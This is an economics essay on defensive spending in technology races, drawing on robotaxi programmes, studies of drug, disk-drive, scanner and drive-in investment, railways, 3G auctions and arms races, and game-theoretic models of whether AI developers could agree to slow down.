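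A shortage of cash explains Uber's exit better than it explains the others. Uber was losing money and trying to become profitable, and the pandemic had cut demand for rides. GM, by contrast, had the money, and its shares had risen 47% in the year before it stopped funding Cruise.

Changes of chief executive probably made it easier for companies to quit, since a new boss can write off a predecessor's project without admitting a mistake. Kalanick lost his job at Uber in 2017, and his successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, gave up the self-driving unit. The chief executives who had arranged the partnership between Ford and Volkswagen had both left by the time Argo closed. GM is the exception, since Mary Barra ran the company both when it bought Cruise and when it gave up the project.

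GM is also the hardest case to explain for the view that fear of rivals keeps companies spending. By December 2024 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles and preparing to enter three more cities. GM left the business instead of raising its budget, and gave "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market" as one of its reasons, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*. Cruise had brought in less than $500 million in eight years, against a plan for $1 billion in 2025 alone.

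But an investment's defensive value depends on how much it changes the outcome, not just on the size of the threat. Waymo was so far ahead that another billion dollars for Cruise would hardly have slowed it. Coming second would also have done little to protect GM's main business, which is selling cars to people who want to own them. RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024) quoted Barra as saying that "a robotaxi business is not GM's core business". Waymo also buys its cars from carmakers, so its success can bring them orders. GM could therefore believe Waymo would succeed and still see little defensive value in Cruise.

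Investors broadly agreed, and GM's shares rose about 3% after the announcement. That is roughly $1.7 billion, based on Mathews's figure of $57 billion for GM's market value. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year, and savings of $1 billion a year that lasted forever would be worth about $10 billion at a 10% discount rate. The smaller rise in the shares suggests that investors either had already expected GM to stop or thought it was giving up something of value.

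Among the companies that stayed, Alphabet and Amazon, which owns the robotaxi company Zoox, had no taxi or car business to protect and were rich enough to wait for a new source of profit. Tesla, the only large American carmaker still trying, was selling self-driving features to its customers in the meantime. Uber, Ford and GM had much more existing business at risk, but they left. Fear of rivals helped bring companies into this race quickly, but patience and money seem to have mattered more for staying in it.

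### Waymo's growth and Uber's survival

Kalanick's forecast is now more than ten years old, and Waymo has become the rival he described. Electrek reported early in 2026 that Waymo was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week in 10 US cities and aiming for a million by the end of the year. By September it was in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October it opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Later that month it began adding nearly 250 square miles to its territory within a week, across five areas including Los Angeles and San Diego, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used the state regulator's data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in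 California in September, or about 357,000 a week, nearly as many as the company's total across all its cities early in the year.

Uber is still growing. In the third quarter of 2026, its customers took 4.1 billion trips, 16% more than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). Bookings for rides, excluding deliveries, rose 18%. Uber's worldwide total was about 315 million trips a week, including deliveries, or almost 900 for each Waymo ride in California. Khosrowshahi described Uber's business as very healthy even in San Francisco, where Waymo has its largest fleet.

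So the most extreme version of the fear was wrong, at least about timing. The main reason, which Stratechery predicted in 2016, is that a company has to build and approve driverless cars one at a time. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) sets out Bloomberg's estimates by city, which put Waymo's fleet at 3,600 cars or more in September 2026, while Uber has millions of drivers. Hubbard also found that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger, so each additional ride is probably still expensive.

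Drivers, as well as Uber's shareholders, may have borne some of the damage. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles had been working and earning less since Waymo arrived. Uber does not employ most of its drivers or own their cars, so it has few fixed costs to cover when it loses trips and is much better off than a carmaker with a half-empty factory would be.

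Shareholders still take the threat seriously. When Waymo announced in December 2024 that it would come to Miami, Uber's and Lyft's shares each fell by about a tenth. By 4 August 2026, Uber's shares had fallen 28% since the start of the year, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies had gained 13%, according to CFi.CN's *Uber Robotaxi合作突生变故 Waymo分手拖累股价表现* (2026). Not all of that gap is due to Waymo, but an analyst at the research firm Morningstar cut an estimate of an Uber share's value from $85 to $76 specifically because of growing competition from Waymo in cities.

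Uber has roughly two billion shares, so that cut is worth about $18 billion. If Uber's own programme had cost $10 billion, as much as GM lost on Cruise, it would have needed at least a 55% chance of preventing the entire loss to be worth funding for defence alone. Uber's chances were surely lower in 2020, when it was behind Waymo and short of money. This calculation leaves out any profit from the technology, and $18 billion will prove too low if Waymo keeps growing and Uber cannot find another supplier. On the figures so far, though, Uber's decision to stop looks reasonable.

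Kalanick disagrees. At a conference in March 2025 he said he wished Uber had its own driverless ride service, and argued that its programme had been second only to Waymo's and catching up when his successors ended it. But he had admitted in 2016 that Uber was behind, and as a founder he is unlikely to be neutral about a project that others cancelled. He is still pursuing the technology. Fortune (2026) reported in March 2026 that his new robotics company, Atoms, was close to buying Pronto, a startup that makes self-driving systems for mines and industrial sites.

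### Partnering instead of building

When Argo closed, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said of fully driverless cars that "we won't necessarily have to create that technology ourselves". That view may be the most important change between 2016 and 2022. If a company can buy a breakthrough from whoever makes it, it loses much less when a rival succeeds or when it gives up its own research. Volkswagen took the same view. In the month Argo closed, Volkswagen announced a €2.4 billion deal to invest in China's Horizon Robotics. It also kept its plan for a driverless service in Hamburg by 2025, but changed partners.

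Uber went furthest, turning after 2020 to companies such as Waymo and Cruise. Fortune (2025) reported that by 2025 Khosrowshahi was telling investors that Uber was uniquely placed to win a share of a market worth more than $1 trillion. On a call with analysts, Uber (2025) described its aim as a "hybrid future" in which human drivers and driverless cars serve the same customers. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo's cars became available only through Uber. This was very cheap insurance for Uber, because Waymo paid for the research and the cars, while Waymo got customers without having to attract them itself.

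The arrangement is vulnerable because Waymo needs Uber less as more people use Waymo's own app. In June 2026 Uber stopped offering Waymo rides in Phoenix. In July Waymo gave notice that it would launch its app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028, ending Uber's exclusive rights there. *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026) reports that Uber's shares fell more than 4% that day, a loss of roughly $6 billion. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, later called booking through Uber a "crapshoot" because a customer who wants a Waymo may not get one, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026).

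Khosrowshahi said Uber expects to have about 700 driverless vehicles on its app by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 in 2027 (ABC Bourse, *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street*, 2026). Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 500 cars in Austin and Atlanta. If Uber's count includes those cars, most of its driverless vehicles come from Waymo, which is loosening its ties with Uber.

Gans and Stern's argument about research as a bargaining tool applies well here, because Uber lost some bargaining power with Waymo when it gave up its own self-driving unit. It can recover part of that power by making suppliers compete, and the end of exclusivity leaves it free to bring Waymo's competitors to both cities. That will work only if one of them is good enough. According to Electrek, Tesla was running about 35 cars in Austin early in 2026, nearly all with a safety supervisor on board.

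In *Uber Earnings*, a Morningstar note on the third quarter, Szumski (2026) writes that Uber may also have to finance driverless cars itself because Waymo is entering new cities alone. Partnerships were meant to avoid that kind of spending. Washenko (2026), in *Uber is no longer offering Waymo rides in Phoenix*, likewise expects Uber to rely more on its own robotaxis. The partnership put off much of Uber's defensive spending for several years, until Uber was profitable and the technology had been shown to work, but it did not remove the need for that spending. The delay was valuable, as the option to wait was for the companies in Pindyck's examples.

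A supplier's choice of partner can matter a lot. In September 2025 Waymo chose Lyft to help run its cars in Nashville. Lyft's shares rose 13% that day and Uber's fell, although neither company had improved its own technology.

GM abandoned Cruise's taxi service but kept working on self-driving technology. It moved Cruise's engineers into its work on driver assistance, and in October 2025 it announced that from 2028 some of its cars, beginning with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ, would drive on highways without the driver having to watch the road. This protects GM's existing business more directly than Cruise did, since a buyer who wants that feature might otherwise choose a Tesla.

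### How far the comparison with AI goes

Kalanick's fear in 2016 closely resembles what Microsoft's executives wrote about Google in 2019. In both cases, a successful company found that a richer competitor was years ahead in a technology that could undermine its main business, and bought outside expertise to catch up. Both also invested in or worked with a company that later competed with them. But Uber's and the carmakers' programmes ended largely because income was so far away, and AI companies are in a very different position.

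Cruise lost more than $20 for every dollar of revenue. The leading AI labs already have large revenues, and cloud companies have customers waiting for capacity. A large cloud company that stopped fearing its rivals would still have a commercial reason to keep expanding many of its data centres. GM had no such reason to keep funding Cruise. But this reason doesn't apply to training runs for models that may never earn back their cost. Those runs are closer to what Ford was paying for at Argo.

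AI companies are also spending far more than the carmakers did. GM's operating losses on Cruise over eight years total less than three weeks of Alphabet's planned capital expenditure for 2026. GM could stop without endangering the company, and its shares rose when it did. An AI company that stopped now would have chips losing value, years of purchase commitments and perhaps lenders to repay. But even a very rich company cannot keep spending at this rate without enough revenue, so if AI revenue disappointed, a shortage of cash would probably force it to decide whether to continue much sooner than it did for the carmakers.

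A robotaxi is useful only for giving rides, but chips bought for an AI model can also be used to serve cloud customers, select advertisements or answer search queries. An AI company that loses one contest can therefore put much of its investment to other use. However, this variety of uses makes partnering riskier. Waymo competes with Uber only for rides, whereas an AI lab that supplies a software company with a model may also sell assistants, coding tools and search to that company's customers.

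Regulators had unusual power over self-driving cars. California took Cruise off the road by suspending its permits, and a robotaxi company has to prepare for each new city separately. AI developers can release a model in many countries on the same day, and an accident involving a model does not normally force its developer to stop serving customers for a year. Unless governments change this, accidents may not raise AI developers' costs the way they raised Uber's and GM's.

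For the defensive motive, the most important difference between self-driving cars and AI is speed. Waymo needed about 17 years from the start of Google's project to reach 14 cities, and it still has to add a car for every few dozen rides a day. This slow expansion gave Uber time to abandon its programme, become profitable and look for partners before the threat was large. New AI models appear every few months and reach existing customers almost at once, so a company that waited to see who won might have much less time to respond. Followers can also move quickly, as DeepSeek showed in 2025. If they continue to catch up within months, an AI company that stopped training its own models should be able to choose among several suppliers, which would make it safer than Uber is with Waymo. But if one lab gained a large lead and kept its best model for its own products, the company would be unable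 to buy a comparable one.

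## Evidence from earlier technology races

The race to build self-driving cars is a single case, and people remember it partly because so many companies failed. Economists have also studied rivalry in industries with enough companies or local markets to test for its effects statistically.

### Drug companies that did not react

Textbooks often illustrate a patent race with two drug companies chasing the same molecule. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, tested whether drug companies behave this way. Ten large companies, which did about a quarter of the world's drug research, gave them confidential figures covering more than 17 years of spending on individual research programmes, such as the search for one type of blood pressure drug. Cockburn described the work again in a talk printed in *Risk and Return* (Office of Health Economics, 1999).

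Cockburn compared a patent race to the Klondike gold rush. If drug companies were racing, each should spend more when its rivals did, and each discovery by a rival should leave less to find. To test the first prediction, the study compared a company's spending in a field with its rivals' spending in the same field. It adjusted for demand and scientific news, because a discovery that encouraged every company to invest would otherwise have looked like a race. One sign of news was the subjects of the 100 most cited life-science papers each year.

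Cockburn and Henderson found that a company's spending was only weakly related to its rivals' spending, and the relationship disappeared once they allowed for new scientific opportunities. Changes in a company's spending were unrelated to changes in its rivals' spending. By far the best predictor of a company's spending on a programme was its spending on that programme the year before.

The second prediction failed too. When a company's rivals produced 10% more important patents per research dollar than average, the company itself produced about 2% more. Rivals' discoveries seem to have helped more than they hurt, as theory predicts for races in which losers can learn from the winner. Cockburn attributes this to drug research offering many prizes instead of one.

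Cockburn and Henderson acknowledge that their results don't rule out strategic behaviour. When the leader spends more, a company far behind may sensibly give up while a close competitor speeds up, and the two reactions could cancel out in an average. The study also covers only drug discovery, not the clinical trials that follow.

The study is a weak guide to AI for two reasons. A company can react only to spending it knows about, and these figures were secret, whereas the hyperscalers publish their capital spending every quarter. Drug budgets also changed slowly from year to year, unlike AI spending. But the study shows that heavy research spending and valuable patents are not enough to start a race.

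### Disk drives and the missing comparison

Hard disk drives are a closer parallel. Their makers moved to smaller disks several times between the 1970s and the 1990s, and each move gave newcomers an opening. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, even after allowing for technical opportunities, shortages of finance and the turnover of firms. The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where many newcomers were entering. Any one rival's moves should matter less in those conditions, so rivalry explains the pattern more convincingly than, say, the ease of copying a leader.

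It is less clear that the trailing firms were defending anything. Lerner's result fits the replacement effect in Reinganum's theory, and these firms may only have wanted to take the leader's profit.

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to separate these motives in the shift from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch hard drives. Only about half of the established makers in this industry ever adopted the next size of disk, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. They may have delayed because they felt little threat, or because they felt threatened but had a stronger reason to wait.

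To tell which, we would need to know what the same firms would have done if adopting early could not discourage anyone else. Nobody can observe that, so Igami used a structural model, which estimates the costs and profits behind firms' decisions and then recalculates those decisions under different conditions. As the 2013 draft explains, Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily customers switched between old and new drives. Igami then inferred firms' production costs from the quantities they chose to produce, and calculated the profit each would earn with any number of competitors. Next, Igami estimated the cost of adopting the new drive that best explains which firms adopted it and when, assuming that each firm looks ahead and expects its rivals to do the same.

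In the last step, Igami solves the model again without preemption. The only change is that each firm now assumes it cannot influence how many competitors it will have. It still wants profit and expects competition. Suppose that adopting a year early would cost a firm 12 and bring in 10 in extra sales, plus another 5 because a rival would then stay out. In the original model, the firm adopts early and gains 3. Without preemption, it doesn't count the 5, so it expects to lose 2 by adopting early and waits.

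The table gives the draft's results. The gap is the share of newcomers that had adopted the new drive minus the share of established makers that had, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Version of the model | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| As estimated | 10.3 |
| Established makers ignore the damage to their old products | 5.3 |
| No firm tries to influence its rivals | 16.5 |
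| Newcomers and established makers have the same adoption cost | 51.7 |

Without preemption, established makers would have lagged 59% further behind newcomers. They had this reason to hurry and could adopt the new drive for less than half of what it cost newcomers, but they were still late because it would have taken sales from their old drives. In the draft, removing that concern closes about half of the gap; in the published version, it accounts for at least 57%. An established company can therefore move more slowly than its challengers even when the threat from them speeds it up.

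In the model, an established maker's chance of adopting the new drive in a given year rose to 37% in 1988 and then fell to 1%, because about a dozen firms were already making the drives and a latecomer could no longer expect to recover its costs.

These estimates depend on the model's assumptions. Igami assumes that firms forecast their rivals' behaviour correctly, so the model cannot detect spending driven by mistaken fear. The version without preemption also removes all other strategic responses, and Igami notes that it could also fairly be called "no dynamic strategic interaction".

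### Hospital scanners and drive-in cinemas

*The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI* (Schmidt-Dengler, 2006) used a similar model to study when US hospitals bought magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners. Hospitals compete mostly with others nearby, so differences between local markets helped identify the effect of competition. Competition substantially changed both the timing of purchases and hospitals' profits. Most of the change came from business stealing, and preemption accounted for a significant but small share.

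Suppose a hospital could attract 50 patients a year from a neighbouring hospital by buying a scanner. That is business stealing, and it makes the scanner worth buying even if the neighbour's plans are fixed. If, to persuade the neighbour to wait, the hospital buys the scanner two years sooner than it otherwise would, buying early is preemption.

Hospitals may have had a lot to defend even though the share for preemption is small. Once the first hospital has its scanner, the neighbour may buy one to win back some of the 50 patients. That purchase has insurance value because it reduces a loss the neighbour can no longer prevent. A study that separates only business stealing from preemption will count this value under business stealing.

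The clearest test for preemption concerns drive-in cinemas, which spread across the US after the Second World War. In *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, Gil, Houde and colleagues (2024) point out that opening early can keep a competitor out only in a mid-sized market. A small market would never attract a second cinema, and a large one will attract several whatever the first owner does. Early openings should therefore be unusually common in mid-sized markets if preemption matters, but steadily more common as markets grow if owners only follow profit.

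Gil and colleagues measured market size for drive-in cinemas by the share of warm days in a year, because drive-ins closed in bad weather and they needed a measure that did not also affect building costs. In 2,713 US counties between 1945 and 1957, the number of drive-ins that eventually opened rose steadily with the share of warm days. The chance of one opening before 1950 did not rise steadily, which fits preemption in mid-sized markets.

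They then built a structural model and compared it with one in which every company commits to its plan in advance, so no company can change a rival's plan by opening first. In the 2024 draft, preemption increased the number of early cinemas in mid-sized markets by as much as 50%. The final version lowers that maximum to 40%, according to Compass Lexecon (2026), the consultancy where one of the economists works. Preemption therefore explains at most about 30% of the early cinemas in those markets (0.4 ÷ 1.4).

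Equipment was getting cheaper and better each year, so entering early to preempt rivals raised companies' entry costs, but only by about 5%. It reduced their expected value by 1% and hardly changed the eventual number of cinemas. Rivalry brought forward spending that would have happened anyway, so it could explain much of a sudden boom while adding little to the total built.

Most of these companies had no cinema in the county to protect, so their motive was not defensive as the three-term formula defines it. The studies' measure of preemption therefore includes some ordinary pursuit of a prize, but it leaves out insurance, so the estimates could be higher or lower than the true defensive share.

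### Railways in the 1840s

Unlike these industries, British railways had a boom on the scale of AI's. The network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to more than 6,000 in 1850, and in 1846 Parliament passed more than 250 Acts authorising new lines. Railway shares peaked in 1845 and then lost more than half their value. Companies never built about a third of the mileage Parliament had approved.

Rivalry drove some of the investment in British railways. A new railway needed an Act of Parliament, and if an established company did not propose a line through a district, Parliament might give the route to another company. Companies also bought existing lines to keep competitors out. In 1845, for example, the Midland Railway agreed to take over the route between Bristol and Birmingham before the Great Western could get it, though the Great Western reached Birmingham by another route in 1852.

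But the railways were rivals before and after the boom, so rivalry doesn't explain its timing well. Other conditions had changed. The Bank of England cut its lending rate to 2.5% in 1844, while the best railways were paying dividends of up to 10%. Investors could also subscribe for new shares by putting down about a tenth of the price and paying the rest when the company asked for it.

Many of the schemes came from new companies that had no line to defend and were responding to low interest rates and high hopes. But each scheme threatened the established railway nearby, so optimism can lead even companies that do not share it to spend defensively. No one can reliably say how much of the mileage each motive produced. The motives would be similarly hard to separate in AI if new labs raised money easily and older companies felt they had to respond.

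### The 3G auctions

Mobile phone companies spent heavily around 2000 on licences for third-generation (3G) networks, which promised internet access on phones. Britain raised £22.5 billion from five licences in April 2000, and Germany raised about €50 billion in August. Existing operators had a strong defensive reason to bid, because without a licence they could expect to lose customers as the new networks replaced the old.

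The British auction shows why a high price does not prove a defensive motive. All four existing operators won licences, and the fifth was reserved for a newcomer. Bidding ended when NTL Mobile, which had no mobile network of its own, dropped out. The price of the cheapest licences therefore depended on how much profit a newcomer hoped to make. The existing operators might have paid far more to protect their business, but the auction ended before they had to bid that much.

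Germany's spectrum auction is better evidence of preemption. The government sold 12 blocks of radio spectrum, and each bidder needed at least two. After one of the seven bidders withdrew, the other six could have taken two blocks each. Deutsche Telekom and Mannesmann kept bidding for a third block, and the total price rose by tens of billions of marks before they gave up. The six companies still ended up with two blocks each. The two leaders may have been trying to drive out a weaker competitor, though they may also have wanted the extra capacity.

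Easy finance also mattered. Telecoms shares reached record highs in March 2000, and lenders were eager. By December, investors had lost confidence and competition for licences had collapsed. Switzerland then sold four licences to the only four bidders left for about 205 million Swiss francs, or less than 30 francs per resident, compared with roughly £380 per resident in Britain. Existing Swiss operators needed the same technology just as much, but they paid very little for the protection it gave them because they faced so little competition for the licences.

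The licence fees moved money from shareholders to governments without building anything, whereas a data centre bought because of the same fear can still serve customers.

### Rivals who were not racing

Companies in these commercial races had real competitors, but *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two military projects that the US pursued against an opponent that was hardly racing. Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, relies mainly on books by Richard Rhodes and by Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who later turned against the arms race.

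The first project was the atomic bomb. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt in August 1939, and Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US GDP in a year. The June forecast for the five largest AI spenders in 2026 is equivalent to 2.4% of US GDP. According to Belfield, the Nazi leadership decided against a comparable effort in June 1942 because a bomb would take three or four years, materials and workers were scarce, and Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, could not rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

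Historians broadly support this account but make the mistake look more understandable. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, dates the main decision a few months earlier, when the army concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war and handed over the research. Work continued on a laboratory scale. Germany had started a military fission programme in 1939, so the fear was well founded when Einstein signed the letter, but it became wrong at about the time American spending became large.

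Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew. Suppose officials in 1942 had thought there was a one in ten chance of a German bomb, and that an American bomb would prevent the harm from it. The project would then have been worth its cost if that harm was more than ten times as great. It was a form of insurance, since work in New Mexico did nothing to slow the Germans, and insurance can be worth buying even if the danger never arrives.

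The Manhattan Project is harder to defend as insurance after late 1944, when Allied investigators captured German papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress the Germans had made. Joseph Rotblat heard at about that time that there was no German bomb to deter, and he was the only scientist to resign from the project for that reason. By then most of the money had been spent, a finished bomb could be used against Japan, and the project had become hard to stop.

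The second project was the build-up of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Ellsberg recalled that in 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1961, and possibly by 1959. He wrote that new intelligence in 1961 found four Soviet ICBMs, against about forty American ones. The official US estimate of September 1961, now declassified, gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. On either figure, the "missile gap" was in America's favour. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

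Belfield thinks the mistaken fear of a missile gap may have brought ICBMs forward by about five years. The dates make this doubtful. The US gave the missiles top priority in 1955 and made its first test flight in June 1957, two months before the first successful Soviet test and five months before the Gaither Report warned of a gap. The fear more plausibly affected how many missiles the US built and how quickly it put them into service.

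Even that effect is uncertain, because the build-up continued after the fear had gone. Belfield notes that the US did not slow down between 1960 and 1962, and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. If the missile gap had been the deciding reason, the US should have made cuts once it learned that the gap did not exist. But the armed services, the manufacturers and the politicians who had campaigned on the issue all had other reasons to continue, and a large missile force might still have seemed useful against an opponent that could start building later.

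AI companies are unlikely to repeat the simplest form of this mistake, because their rivals are plainly building data centres and releasing models. They could more easily misjudge how close a rival is to a breakthrough, or whether its lead would last. Like Khrushchev, a company could also mislead its competitors, for example by announcing a data centre it could not afford to finish.

### Which races people study

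Belfield gives further examples of mistaken races. US intelligence in the mid-1950s expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, but the Soviet Union built only 93 of the model in question. In the 1970s the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme, partly because it assumed that the US was still secretly running one, though President Nixon had closed the US programme. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. The US expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years.

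When a reader objected that the main cases all pointed the same way, Belfield accepted that they could be criticised as chosen for their outcome, but said they were meant as a warning, not an estimate of how often such mistakes happen. The bias from such a choice can be large. Suppose 10 of 40 defensive programmes rested on a false belief about a rival. If historians write a well-known account of half of the mistaken programmes but only a tenth of the others, readers will hear of five mistakes and three sound decisions, and will think that 63% of such programmes are mistaken when the true figure is 25%.

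The industry studies avoid some of this bias because they include companies and counties where nothing dramatic happened, but economists still chose which industries to study. Drug research was the textbook case of racing, and Igami picked disk drives as the standard example of newcomers displacing established firms. If anything, those choices should have made strong effects of rivalry easier to find. Yet preemption was not clearly the main reason for investing in any of the four industries, and Cockburn and Henderson found no reliable sign of it in drug discovery. Large preemptive spending is probably less common than the famous races suggest, and where it occurs, it may bring investment forward more than it increases the total.

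The evidence is also biased because it hides successful defence. As Gil and colleagues point out, a market in which an early investor scared off every competitor looks just like one that no competitor wanted to enter. For example, a count of rival railway schemes omits any line that was never proposed because an established company had already claimed the valley.

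## What defensive spending implies for slowing a race

If companies build partly because they fear each other, they might all be willing to build less together. The argument for a joint slowdown rests on five premises:

1. Much of the spending is pivotally defensive, so companies would not make it if they had nothing to protect from a rival.
2. The threat to each company shrinks when its rivals slow down.
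3. Everyone who could win the race takes part.
4. Each company can tell whether the others are keeping their word.
5. No company gains by racing while the others hold back.

If all five hold, companies that trust each other to slow down have no reason to break the agreement.

Fear of rivals appears to drive only part of the spending. Cloud companies have customers waiting for capacity, and Kahn (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. Fear of rivals is more likely to be the deciding factor in training runs for new models, so a limit on training or research should meet less resistance than a cap on total capital spending.

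The second premise is safer, and it holds for spending driven by career risk as well as for defence.

The fifth premise is easy to overlook because it seems to follow from the first, but it doesn't.

### Two games with the same fear

In this invented example, two companies are each worth 100 if neither makes a breakthrough. Each can go slowly, or race at an extra cost of 50. A company that races alone has a 60% chance of a breakthrough. If both race, each has a 40% chance of making the breakthrough first. The winner is worth 200, and the loser is worth 60 if it raced and 20 if it did not. Each cell gives company A's expected value, then company B's, after the cost of racing.

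| Prisoner's dilemma | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 100, 100 | 52, 110 |
| A races | 110, 52 | 74, 74 |

Racing is better for A whatever B does. If B goes slowly, A gets 110 by racing instead of 100, and if B races, A gets 74 by racing instead of 52. The same is true for B, so both race and end up with 74, although both could have had 100. An agreement to go slowly would need enforcement, because each company would gain 10 by breaking it while the other kept it.

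Now suppose that winning is worth 170 instead of 200.

| Assurance game | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 100, 100 | 52, 92 |
| A races | 92, 52 | 62, 62 |

A still does better to race if B races, but if B goes slowly, A prefers to go slowly too. Economists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. The companies can get stuck in a race that neither wants, but once each is confident that the other will go slowly, neither has a reason to race.

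In both games, defensive value is what makes A race when B races. A's stand-alone return from racing is then 40 in the prisoner's dilemma and 28 in the assurance game, both below the cost of 50, and defensive value adds 32. When B goes slowly, A has nothing to defend against, but its better chance of winning raises its stand-alone return to 60 in the prisoner's dilemma, which makes cheating profitable, and to 42 in the assurance game, which does not. Whether companies would keep an agreement therefore depends on what one of them could gain by racing alone, so evidence that they spend out of fear is not evidence that they would keep it.

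In the assurance game, A should go slowly if it thinks there is at least a 56% chance that B will too. If a company that went slowly and lost were worth nothing instead of 20, A would need to be 73% sure. The companies with the most to lose may therefore be the hardest to reassure, even though they would have no more reason than others to cheat.

### How shared danger changes the game

A risk of catastrophe can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, modelled two countries that can develop AI at a normal or an accelerated pace. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If they move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that keeps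 to the normal pace while the other accelerates has only a chance of x. If either country accelerates, both pay an expected cost of c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24. If the shared cost is below 24, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is above 24, each prefers to keep to the normal pace as long as the other does.

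Even a very large shared harm gives a country no reason to go slowly against a rival that is accelerating, because it would suffer that harm anyway. This assumes that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger, and Abraham and colleagues note that changing the assumption would change the game. With the figures above, if the second country's acceleration added more than 24 to the harm each suffers, a country would do better to go slowly even if its rival accelerated.

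The model also has no outcome in which AGI never arrives and existing business continues. A − B is therefore the whole competitive threat, and the model cannot be used to distinguish defensive spending from spending to win a prize.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers a race in which both sides can decline to build. Building alone is attractive only if the chance of catastrophe is below a threshold. That threshold is 10% if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, and Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both given estimates of at least 10%. As in the tables above, the threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about governments in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing for it would also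 risk war, loss of control and damage to democracy, so states face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

These arguments depend on what decision-makers believe. A treaty that is stable among people who put the risk at 20% may not last under successors who put it at 2%.

### Repeated choices

Companies and governments can change their pace during a race, and Abraham and colleagues show that this can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. With the figures above and a shared cost of 10, in every round without AGI each country earns 5 if both go slowly and 3 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 7. Each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once.

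Keeping the agreement is worth 22 more than breaking it if there is a 90% chance that a round passes without AGI, but 2 less if the chance is only 50%. The threat of retaliation works when there is plenty of time left to carry it out, so an agreement becomes fragile as a breakthrough seems closer.

Defensive spending makes a race easier to slow, because when companies' extra spending mostly cancels out, they all earn more by going slowly together (5 a round instead of 3). Strong demand makes slowing harder, since a company with customers waiting could earn much more than 7 by moving ahead alone.

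### A catastrophe that drops out of the decision

Tan reaches a darker conclusion, first in 2025 and then in a revised paper in 2026. Two players must decide when to deploy AGI. The prize is V, deployment costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each player suffers a harm of H, whoever deployed it. The player that comes second gets a share s of the prize. The expected values are

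first: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)H − I

second: sπV − (1 − π)H.

The expected harm, (1 − π)H, appears in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. Being first is better whenever

V > I ÷ ((1 − 2s)π).

Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 40, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the harm if it is unsafe is 500. The second player gets no prize but still bears the harm. Deploying first is worth 80 − 100 − 40 = −60 and coming second is worth −100, so a player deploys even though it expects to lose 60. If the other figures stay fixed, players want to be first once the prize exceeds 50, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 175. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". Doubling the harm to 1,000 raises the upper limit to 300 but leaves the lower one at 50, so greater harm widens the region without making players more careful.

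The harm drops out only because each player assumes that the other will deploy if it does not. If both waited, both would get zero, which is much better than −60. Let r be the chance that the rival deploys while the player waits. Waiting is then worth −100r, and deploying is better only if r is above 60%. With a harm of 1,000, r would have to be above 80%. The size of the harm therefore matters whenever the rival might wait.

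Tan says the model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. In the suicide region, the race is an assurance game in which the players have lost confidence in each other. The result explains why such a race is hard to leave, but it does not show that an agreement would fail if the players came to trust it.

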